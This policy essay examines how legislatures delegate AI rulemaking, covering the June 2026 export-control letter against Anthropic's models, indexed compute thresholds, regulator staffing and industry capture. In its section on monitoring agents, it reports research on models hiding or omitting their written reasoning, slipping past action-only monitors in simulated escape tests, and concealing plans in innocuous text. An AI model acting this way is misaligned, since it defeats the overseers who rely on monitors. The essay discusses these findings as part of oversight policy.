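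In November 2026, BIS issued another interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (November 2026). Chinese companies had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import, a fairly obvious alternative that the export rules had failed to cover for several years.

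### A letter instead of a rule

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received what was probably a letter of this kind from the Commerce Department. It ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls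 this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

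The Commerce Department lifted the requirement in a letter dated 30 June (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

This letter was faster than any other procedure described here, but it didn't update any requirement. It applied to one company and two models, and other developers could not learn from it what level of cyber capability was too high or what safeguards would be enough. Rozenshtein describes it as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

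ESMA's emergency decision suggests that a regulator can act quickly without such secrecy. ESMA acted within weeks of the crash, and its decision still gave detailed reasons, market data and an end date. The Commerce Department published neither its order nor its reasons. It had a good argument for withholding the details of a method for bypassing safeguards, but it could still have published the legal basis, the standard it applied and the date the order would lapse.

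Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and explicitly rejected compulsory licensing. The think tank R Street Institute argues that the letter was the kind of compulsory clearance the order had ruled out, "applied with even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced".

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He had set out the reasoning earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. Conner thinks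 a company can hardly treat a request as voluntary when it has seen a rival lose its two best models overnight to the same government.

This convincingly describes the pressure on companies, although a real licensing law would at least tell them how to get a licence. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a wider pattern of case-by-case interventions that create uncertainty for the industry.

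Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. ESMA has a similar power. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for a statutory standard that companies can cite and courts can enforce.

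### Triggers that need no decision

All these procedures depend on an official choosing to act. EU rules on share trading include a restriction that applies automatically when trading passes a threshold, without a committee vote. Trading venues can use waivers that let some trades take place without the usual advance publication of prices. In the version of the law that EU Monitor reproduces, if trades under certain waivers exceed 7% of all EU trading in a share over the previous year, venues must stop using those waivers for six months. ESMA publishes the percentages within five working days of the end of each month, and venues must act within two working days after that.

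This works because trading volume is easy to count and the law specifies who counts it. Training compute is also countable, at least by the developer. Capabilities are harder to measure, but the June 2026 executive order relies on them. It covers models that reach a threshold set through classified benchmarking, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, and the National Security Agency does the testing.

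A trigger based on tested capability doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve, because a model that can write a dangerous cyberattack fails the test however little compute it took to train. But a developer can't get a test result until a model exists, whereas it can calculate compute before training starts. A model may also perform worse on the test than it would in the hands of a skilled user. Developers can train their models to do well or badly on a public test, but if the test is classified, they have to guess whether their models will pass. A regulator could publish the standard and some sample questions and keep the actual test secret, as examiners do.

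### An indexed threshold, with numbers

A legislature could instead keep a compute threshold and index it to algorithmic progress, as governments index pensions to prices. Using the model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the formula would be

T = T₀ × e^(−(b − b₀)/k),

where *T₀* is the original threshold, *b₀* is the quality of the best algorithms when the law took effect, *b* is their quality now and *k* is how much a model's capability score rises with compute. When *b* goes up, the threshold falls by just enough to keep covering the same capability.

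Suppose the law starts at 10²⁵ operations and *b* rises at Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.297 a year. The middle column uses their average for *k*, and the other two use values close to the lowest and highest among their three model families.

| Time since the start | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.168 | *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 year | 5.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
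| 2 years | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 5.1 × 10²³ |

If the inputs are right, the benefit is large. Suppose the threshold changes every six months and the data take two months to prepare. At sixfold progress a year, the threshold would be wrong by a factor of about 1.3 on the day of each change and 3.3 just before the next one. The error would never exceed that, whereas the error in a fixed threshold keeps growing.

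But the inputs may well be wrong. After two years, the thresholds in the outer columns differ by a factor of almost 20, only because they use different estimates of *k*. A legislature could reduce the harm from a wrong estimate by limiting each change to, say, a factor of four. It could also have every threshold calculated from the starting year with the latest data, so that correcting an old estimate also corrects the threshold.

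Developers could also game the formula, since much of the data comes from them. If the leading companies kept their most efficient models off public tests, the published *b* might rise by only 0.15 a year. After two years the formula would give 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost six times too high. The same kind of error could occur without bad intent. Kaplan said that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, so public data probably understated how efficient those models were.

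The formula could also set the threshold too low. A developer that trained a model on the test questions could raise the model's score by 0.1 without making it more capable, and the formula would cut the threshold by about 45%. Large companies that already comply might not mind, because a lower threshold would extend the rules to their smaller competitors. The body that runs the index would need access to developers' records and the power to exclude suspicious results.

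Even an accurate index could lower the threshold further than legislators intended. After three years at the middle value of *k*, the threshold would be about 5 × 10²² operations. A cluster of 64 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would pass that in 23 days, so the duties would apply to many universities and small firms. If their models were as dangerous as the best models of three years earlier, covering them would serve the law's purpose. But the formula might also have stopped working at small scales, where many efficiency improvements don't apply. A sensible law would set a floor, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, below which the threshold could not fall without a fresh decision. The formula would reach that floor in about 16 months.

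### What happens if nobody acts

A scheduled review is the mildest way to make officials reconsider a rule, but it can end with no change or drag on without producing a draft, as the Commission's review of the compute threshold apparently has.

An expiry date is stronger because the rule lapses if the regulator does nothing. ESMA had to decide every three months whether its emergency threshold was still justified. But when the measure lapsed in March 2021, the looser rule returned and regulators could no longer see the smaller short positions. If a compute threshold lapsed in the same way, the duties attached to it might cover nobody, so a government that wanted less regulation would only have to let the threshold expire.

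The legislature can avoid this by choosing what replaces the expired number. For example, it could have the EU's threshold change every January to the indexing formula's result, unless the Commission adopts a different number and publishes its reasons. The Commission could still correct a bad result, but it would have to justify keeping the old number. Parliament and the Council could object to the Commission's number, as they can now. Before adopting such a rule, they would have to decide what the threshold is for, because the formula above follows a fixed level of danger and would not suit a law meant only for the leading developers.

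## Whether regulators have the expertise

Officials would still need to be able to spot a suspicious figure under an indexed threshold, and the quality of an emergency order depends on their technical judgment. Supporters of delegation assume that regulators employ people with these skills, or at least more of them than legislatures do. That fairly describes EU financial regulation, but AI regulators vary much more in expertise, and on some questions nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule.

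### Where financial regulators get their knowledge

ESMA, the EU's securities authority, planned for 415 people in 2026, including 35 experts on secondment from national authorities, according to its *Budget 2026* (2026). National authorities also provide 38% of its €91.6 million budget. Another 34% comes from fees paid by firms that ESMA supervises directly, such as credit rating agencies, and most of the rest comes from the EU.

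ESMA can draw on more expertise than its headcount suggests. The heads of the national market authorities are the voting members of its Board of Supervisors, which takes its main decisions (ESMA's *Annual Accounts 2025* (2026)). The people who approve a draft standard therefore also run the bodies that license and inspect firms. Staff from these authorities compare individual cases too. They discuss the authorisation of crypto companies, and groups of supervisors jointly follow large cross-border investment firms (ESMA 2025). People who have handled such cases know where firms tend to misread a rule.

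ESMA also has data. It set aside €15.6 million for 2026, about a sixth of its budget, for IT projects that collect information. For example, a year of reports at the lower short-selling threshold helped it judge the cost of making that threshold permanent.

EU law gives an agency's expertise some weight. The preamble to ESMA's founding law says that the Commission should amend the agency's draft technical standards only in very restricted circumstances, because ESMA knows best how markets work day to day. Acceptable reasons include a conflict with EU law or a disproportionate burden. The Commission objected to the draft on subcontracting on such grounds. But the Commission still makes the final decision, and an agency's expertise can't force it to adopt a rule it doesn't want, as its freeze on 115 financial measures showed.

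### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so no outside body drafts rules that the Commission would have to justify changing. Outside experts advised the Commission's science service to raise the compute threshold to 10²⁶ operations, but the Commission could ignore that advice without giving a reason.

In 2026 the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. She said over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Other counts of the unit are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates frontier models in late July. In September, the New York Times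 reported that the safety unit had about 40 people and that the office was still building the expertise it needs for enforcement (summarised by Uuk). Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If so, most of them had apparently not started by September, or had gone to other units.

Whether 40 people are enough depends on how many developers they have to watch. The drafters of the code's safety chapter expected 5 to 15, which would give the unit at least two people for each developer. If hundreds of models were above the compute threshold, each person would have to follow several. An outdated threshold can therefore leave a regulator short of staff. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament who later criticised the Commission's working methods, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units.

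The EU AI Office has had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the obstacles in 2025, when the safety unit still had no head. Job advertisements offered roughly $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million. Applicants had to be EU citizens and wait several months for a decision, and some took other jobs in the meantime. A larger budget would help the office raise salaries, but it would not address the shortage of European specialists.

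The Commission has tried to make up for this by bringing in outside expertise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the Commission planned to spend €9.08 million on contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models.

### Sixty scientists who can raise an alarm

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel. The European Commission announced its 60 members on 1 June 2026, 260 days after applications closed (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Choosing the panel therefore took slightly longer than passing the Digital Omnibus.

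The members include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Most work at universities, according to the European Commission, and their fields include testing what models can do, cyberattacks and measuring compute. The Commission allowed at most three members from any country. Members must have no conflict of interest with AI developers, which protects their independence but rules out many of the people who know the newest models best.

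*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes the panel's main power, the "qualified alert". The panel can vote by simple majority to warn the AI Office that it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, ask the developer to act, or designate it as a model with systemic risk.

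The panel could therefore use an alert to flag a dangerous model that an outdated threshold misses. But it would need evidence about the model, which it cannot demand from a company. It has to ask the AI Office, which can refuse, and at least a third of the panel's members must back the request. The panel also cannot change the threshold or make the Commission designate a model after an alert. It can only give the Commission advice that would be awkward to ignore, which is a weaker role than ESMA's in drafting the rule.

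The panel can at least react quickly to events. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control, models becoming harder to monitor, and AI systems improving themselves.

### Where the scientists are and where the power is

The British government has built a larger team than the EU but given it no power to make rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, describes itself as the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. It tests leading models before and after release, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government. Transformer reports that AISI started with £100 million, over twice the AI Office's funding, and can pay more than most of the civil service. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two members of the AI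 Office moved to AISI in 2025.

AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to develop good practice with companies, which could later inform formal standards. It does not seek to mandate requirements.

Chris Fall, director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), resigned in July after three months in the job (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. A government can lose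 expertise much faster than it can repeal a rule, which can leave the rule in force with few people who know when to revise it.

The centre belongs to the US standards agency, which doesn't regulate companies. The June order against Anthropic came from another part of the Commerce Department.

| Body | Staff | Can it make binding rules? |
|---|---|---|
| ESMA | 415 planned for 2026 | It drafts technical standards, and the Commission adopts them |
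| EU AI Office | More than 140, about 40 of them in the safety unit | It prepares rules, and the Commission adopts them |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical | No |
| US centre for AI standards | Very few, under an acting head since July 2026 | No |
| New York's AI office | Begins to apply the RAISE Act in January 2027 | Yes, to implement that act |

The AI body in the table with the most scientists has no rulemaking power. New York's office can make rules, but it belongs to a financial regulator whose closest experience is in cybersecurity. The claim that delegation lets experts make the decisions is therefore only partly true of AI so far. A government could partly fix this by requiring the rulemaker to consult a body like AISI and to explain publicly why it rejected any of that body's advice.

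### When more staff would not be enough

A regulator may lack people who understand an established method, or there may be no established method. Funding can fix a shortage of people within a few years, but developing a method takes research, which may fail.

Revising a compute threshold is mostly a measurement problem. Officials still have to decide what the threshold is for, but they can count operations reasonably well, and a small team with some outside help could keep the estimates up to date.

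Monitoring AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, is a problem of the second kind. Developers commonly use one AI model to watch another, so that it can block a harmful action in time. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes as it works, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that AISI had tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent were weakening.

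Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

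Suppose a regulator required every developer to have a monitor that catches 90% of staged attempts to misbehave, and one developer's monitor catches 95% of the attempts an agent plans in writing and 60% of the others. If agents plan nine in ten attempts in writing, the monitor catches 91.5% overall and passes. If a newer model plans only half of them in writing, the same monitor catches 77.5% and fails. The regulator would then have to ban the model, lower the standard or prescribe a different method, and nobody has shown which method would work. The 91.5% might also overstate how well the monitor works, because a model that can shape its written reasoning may hide a plan in text that looks harmless.

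Hiring 200 more officials would not give regulators a settled test of whether AI systems can be monitored. AISI has more technical staff than the AI Office has in its whole safety unit, and it sees models before release, yet its paper *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. One recent incident of agent misbehavior happened during AISI's own testing. AISI warned in May that monitoring would probably get harder, and by December some of the properties that monitoring depends on had weakened faster than it expected. A regulator drafting a detailed rule in May to apply six months later would have relied on a forecast that underestimated the speed of change, even though specialists made it.

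*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls the development of better tools for evaluating advanced AI urgent. Government scientists can do some of the missing research, as those at AISI do, but a legislature that delegates the writing of a test should not assume that the regulator can write one soon. In the meantime, the regulator could require developers to report how well their monitors perform on each new model and whether performance has dropped.

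### Whether expertise follows power

Supporters of delegation can reply that regulators gain expertise by regulating. A regulator that can demand information can learn things that outsiders can't, and a new responsibility usually brings money and staff. Governments that waited for the expertise to exist first might wait a very long time.

ESMA's finances suggest that a regulator can raise money for new responsibilities. It earned €0.6 million in 2025 from its new work overseeing critical technology suppliers under DORA, and budgeted for €3.1 million in fees from those suppliers in 2026. Its total budget for 2026 was 21% higher than its 2024 revenue of €75.6 million. But ESMA also reported a sustained high workload as it prepared for several new mandates, so a regulator can be given responsibilities before it has the staff to handle them.

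Experience in financial regulation suggests that requiring firms to report information can help regulators, but slowly. A&O Shearman's *ESMA 2025 report on the quality and use of data* notes that the reporting of derivatives trades reached a steady state during 2025, with stable rules. The law requiring those reports dates from 2012. Supervisors now calculate indicators of market transparency directly from the transactions firms report, though their data on securities lending and investment funds still need work. If it took about 13 years to get reliable data on something as easy to count as trades, AI regulators cannot expect a power to demand information to make them experts by the next generation of models.

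None of this proves that ESMA's rules improved after 2011. A better test would compare how often, before and after they gained staff and data, financial regulators had to correct a threshold because they had misjudged the market. It would also have to account for markets becoming more complicated over the same years.

AISI became expert without any power to write rules, so that power is not strictly necessary for building expertise. It had money, freedom from some civil service procedures and developers willing to cooperate. But a developer can withdraw its cooperation when the findings become inconvenient.

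The AI Office depends less on companies' goodwill than it did. Before August 2026, companies could choose whether to show the EU a model, as when Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. The office can now demand information, and by November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The answers could teach the office's staff a good deal about whether those reports are right, which published research has not settled.

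Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena, who reports the proposal, thinks such access is necessary but not enough while companies still set many of the criteria. Officials who learn mainly from the companies they regulate may also come to share those companies' view of which risks matter.

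## How far industry shapes delegated rules

Critics of delegation fear that officials who get most of their information from companies will eventually write the rules those companies want. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call regulation captured only if it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, and if the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Industry clearly takes part in technical rulemaking far more than anyone else does. It is harder to show how much its participation changes the rules, and harder still to show that legislatures resist the same pressure better.

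### How companies gain influence

A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what more tests would cost, while a regulator often has to ask. The developer can answer truthfully and still influence the rule by choosing what information to volunteer. This matters particularly for costs, because a high estimate helps the developer's case and outsiders can rarely check it.

Companies also have more time and more lawyers. A large bank or AI developer can assign a team to a twelve-week consultation, while a consumer group may have one person covering all EU digital policy.

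Staff move between regulators and firms, and AI companies pay many times what the EU's AI Office does. An official who hopes to join a company may avoid antagonizing it. But people from industry bring knowledge that regulators need, and a regulator that refused to hire them would depend even more on what companies chose to tell it.

Technical rules also attract little public attention. An official who weakens a rule on how to count training compute risks much less criticism than a politician who lifts a well-known ban.

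Carpenter and Moss discuss a subtler form of influence, "cultural capture", in which officials who deal with an industry every day come to think as it does, perhaps without noticing. Firms can also scare off a well-meaning official by threatening lawsuits or political retaliation.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture too readily. They would ask anyone who claims it to provide:

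- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move

Showing that an industry had a motive to influence a regulator, or benefited from its decisions, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in decisions that favoured the industry and soon afterwards took a senior job at a company the agency regulated. They find capture plausible in such cases but warn that plausibility is far from proof. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business until Congress abolished it, comes closest to meeting their standard. Even there, they consider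 the evidence of the industry's own role incomplete.

The EU's compute threshold shows how hard the standard is to meet. Suppose the European Commission had raised it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in 2025, as requested in an industry submission. The rule would have moved towards what companies wanted, and the submission would be evidence of intent. But the outside experts who advised the Commission's science service recommended the same number, so the lobbying might have made no difference. And until the law specifies the threshold's purpose, nobody can show whether a new one harms the public, so nobody can prove capture or rule it out.

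Early theorists of capture mostly feared rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks's complaint that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers fits this concern, because Anthropic, which favours that threshold, can more easily afford the costs. Carpenter and Moss think the opposite problem has caused more alarm in recent decades. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. The Commission's decision to shelve 115 financial measures after industry complaints could be an example, but a critic would have to show that the public needed those measures.

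Capture also comes in degrees. If companies have weakened a rule but it still does more good than harm, fixing it serves the public better than repealing it.

### Who answers consultations

Participation is easier to measure than capture. In *The Interest Ecology of Financial Regulation*, Pagliari and Young (2016) collected 11,866 letters that organisations sent in response to 250 consultations on financial rules, held between 1999 and 2013 in the United States, the EU and international bodies. Business sent about 94% of the letters, non-governmental organisations under 2% and trade unions under 1%. The average consultation drew about 45 letters from business and fewer than three from all other organisations.

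Businesses don't always agree, however. More than half of those who wrote were outside the industry the rule would regulate, such as an insurer commenting on a banking rule. Pagliari and Young sampled 1,391 letters from 108 consultations and coded each one, where they could, as favouring a stricter rule, a looser rule or the rule as proposed. The regulated firms were the most likely to want a looser rule, and other businesses often agreed with them. Unions, consumer groups and NGOs usually disagreed, but they wrote so seldom that almost half of the opposition to the regulated firms came from other businesses.

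Pagliari and Young measured opposition to the regulated industry by combining how much each kind of group took part with how far its position was from the industry's. Opposition was weaker on more technical rules, except among other financial firms, which have their own expertise. Opposition from unions and NGOs rose after the 2008 financial crisis. The level of opposition did not depend on how far a rule had progressed, although Pagliari and Young probably missed the earliest stage, when companies' head start may matter most.

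The effect of complexity is a problem for AI regulation because rules on how to test a model for dangerous abilities are about as technical as rules get. A regulator that simply publishes a draft and waits for comments will probably hear mostly from developers. *Who feeds information to regulators* covers a wide range of consultations by EU agencies and concludes that most of the information comes from the interests the agencies regulate. It also concludes that low participation by others is very persistent, which suggests that the imbalance is hard to change.

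The European supervisory authorities also have standing stakeholder groups, and interest groups have fought over the seats. ESMA's founding law originally gave financial firms ten of the 30 seats in its group and academics at least five. The rest went to consumers, employees, small businesses and other users of financial services. Consumer organisations and unions complained that the stakeholder groups leaned towards industry in practice. Since a 2019 amendment, firms have had 13 seats, users, employees and small businesses have shared 13, and academics have had four.

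This arrangement prevents either side from outvoting the rest, but it doesn't settle who counts as a user. A multinational that issues bonds and a pensioner both use financial services, though they may want very different rules.

### From taking part to changing the rule

Comment letters don't cover private meetings with regulators. After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress passed the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investment in certain funds, but left regulators to write many of the definitions. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) examined the logs of meetings that five federal bodies held before proposing a text. Banks, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93% of the contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone met the agencies about 18 times, according to Jotwell's review of an early version of the paper. Public interest organizations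 had few meetings, and nearly all were group meetings.

The public sent most of the roughly 8,000 letters, but 91% of the total were copies of one form letter that campaign groups had circulated. Another 515 citizens wrote their own letters, expressing a lot of anger at the banks but showing little understanding of the trading in question. The industry sent far fewer letters, but they contained carefully researched arguments about how to interpret the law. Even an official who sympathised with the angry citizens would have found most of the usable wording in the industry's letters.

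Krawiec measured attempts at influence and left their success for later work. To measure success, researchers have to compare what people asked for with what the agency did. Yackee and Yackee did this in 2006 for more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from business influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments.

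In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) found a similar imbalance in the White House's review of more than 1,500 rules. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

These results are worrying, but they do not prove capture. Businesses may be better at spotting real mistakes because they know how a rule would work in practice, and correcting those mistakes serves the public. Other groups can also get rules changed. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar described finding that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A few NGOs that write one detailed comment with engineers and small firms may therefore achieve more than thousands of people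 who send the same letter.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Companies can comment on the EU's harmonised standards for AI, and their employees also help write them. The committee responsible, JTC 21, does not publish a list of its members. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 represented universities and think tanks, and 13 represented civil society.

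The campaign group acknowledges that the count is incomplete. The European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the count would be missing 57. The business share would fall to 39% if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and rise to 68% if all of them did.

The European Commission has given two different answers about who sits on the committee. In January 2025 it told the campaign group that industry still made up the majority, and that this suited highly technical work. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. It based the second answer on a questionnaire that the committee had begun in March 2025. The membership may have changed between the two answers, or some members may not have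 replied to the questionnaire. "Independents" could also include consultants whom the campaign group had counted with business.

A headcount is a poor measure of who does the work. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. Another expert, from a non-profit group, needed nine months to get access to the documents. The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in standard-setting. Each gets between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year, but that money has to cover standards on every subject, and none of the four has a vote.

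A dispute over quality management is a better test of the companies' power. According to an expert on the committee, large technology companies pushed it to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard deals mainly with risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee decided to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled that the international standard did not meet the Act's requirements.

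The companies did not get the text they wanted, but the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Partly because standards were late, the EU later postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which suited much of the industry. Some of the people the campaign group interviewed suspected that companies had caused delays on purpose, but nobody has proved it.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with its technical knowledge. This is a good objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules, but the committee could publish the name of each member's employer without losing any expertise.

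The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### Access to the code of practice

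Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar complaint while experts were drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. When the first draft appeared, Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, two of the chairs, argued that developers would have to reduce risks they were "uniquely placed to address". This explains why the drafters needed to talk to developers, but not why they held those workshops without the other participants.

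The complaint dates from January 2025, six months before the final code, so it could not reflect the result. Independent experts wrote the text, and Meta refused to sign it, which suggests that private access did not get the companies everything they wanted. But the code lets each signatory define its own risk tiers, which most developers probably preferred to fixed limits. To find out whether the workshops mattered, researchers would need to compare what developers asked for in them with the changes between drafts.

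The AI Act tries to make its Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, more balanced. Under Article 67, the Commission appoints the members but must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Within the commercial group, it must also balance small companies and other businesses. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the three European standards bodies. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report.

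This is a sensible design, but the forum can only advise, and having equal numbers of commercial and non-commercial members doesn't give them equal resources. A member from a large AI company can ask colleagues to analyse a draft, while one from a small charity may have to read it alone. Funding research by the non-commercial members would probably help more than giving them extra seats.

### Are legislatures any harder to influence?

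Keeping a rule in legislation protects it from capture only if companies have less influence over legislators than over officials. Pagliari and Young present their own figures alongside those from earlier studies, which allows a rough comparison.

| What researchers counted | Business share |
|---|---|
| US federal lobbying registrations, all subjects (two studies) | 80% and about 83% |
| European Commission consultations, all subjects | 81% |
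| Comments on a random selection of US agency rules | 89% |
| Consultations on financial regulation | 94% |

Business seems to dominate agency rulemaking somewhat more than it dominates lobbying in general. The comparison is rough because American lobbying registrations cover the executive as well as Congress, and the studies define business differently. Business makes up at least four-fifths of the total in every case.

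There is some evidence that legislators can restrain lobbying of agencies. Yackee (2006), *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, examined 40 US rules and 1,444 interest group comments, and found that the groups had less influence on an agency when Congress was paying attention. The president's attention made no such difference. This shows that Congress can be a useful monitor of agencies, but not that it resists lobbying when it writes the rules itself.

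Companies can also influence legislators in ways that don't work on officials, such as campaign contributions. Carpenter and Moss point out that George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 article shaped capture theory, took his classic examples from American state laws. Once a legislature has written an industry's preference into a statute, an agency can do little to correct it.

The AI Act came under this kind of pressure in late 2023, when France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding duties for general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties, and the talks nearly broke down. The December agreement kept binding duties but reserved the strictest for models with systemic risk. The companies lost on the main point, although they had persuaded three of the EU's largest governments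 to back them. Corporate Europe Observatory also blames lobbying of the legislature for a rule that lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, weakened the bill in August 2024, dropping a plan for a new state agency on frontier models, among other things. The legislature passed it that month, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

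The veto of SB 1047 doesn't prove capture either. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is reasonable, especially now that some leading models are trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But the bill would also have let a state agency update the compute threshold every year from 2027, and SB 53, the milder law that California passed in 2025, contains no such power. The opponents of SB 1047 therefore helped defeat a delegated power before any official could use it.

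AI companies have so far had their clearest lobbying successes with legislators and elected leaders. This is partly because few agencies have had any power over AI worth lobbying about, so it doesn't show that agencies resist industry better. But these successes weaken the argument that keeping a compute threshold in legislation protects it from industry influence.

The bigger difference between legislation and rulemaking may be how much of the lobbying outsiders can see. Journalists covered the fights over the AI Act and SB 1047 closely, and voters could find out who wanted what. Krawiec could count the meetings on the Volcker rule only because the agencies chose to publish their logs, which American law did not require. A legislature that delegates AI rules could require regulators to publish such logs from the first meeting, well before there is a draft to comment on.

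## Whether parliaments and courts can control delegated rulemakers

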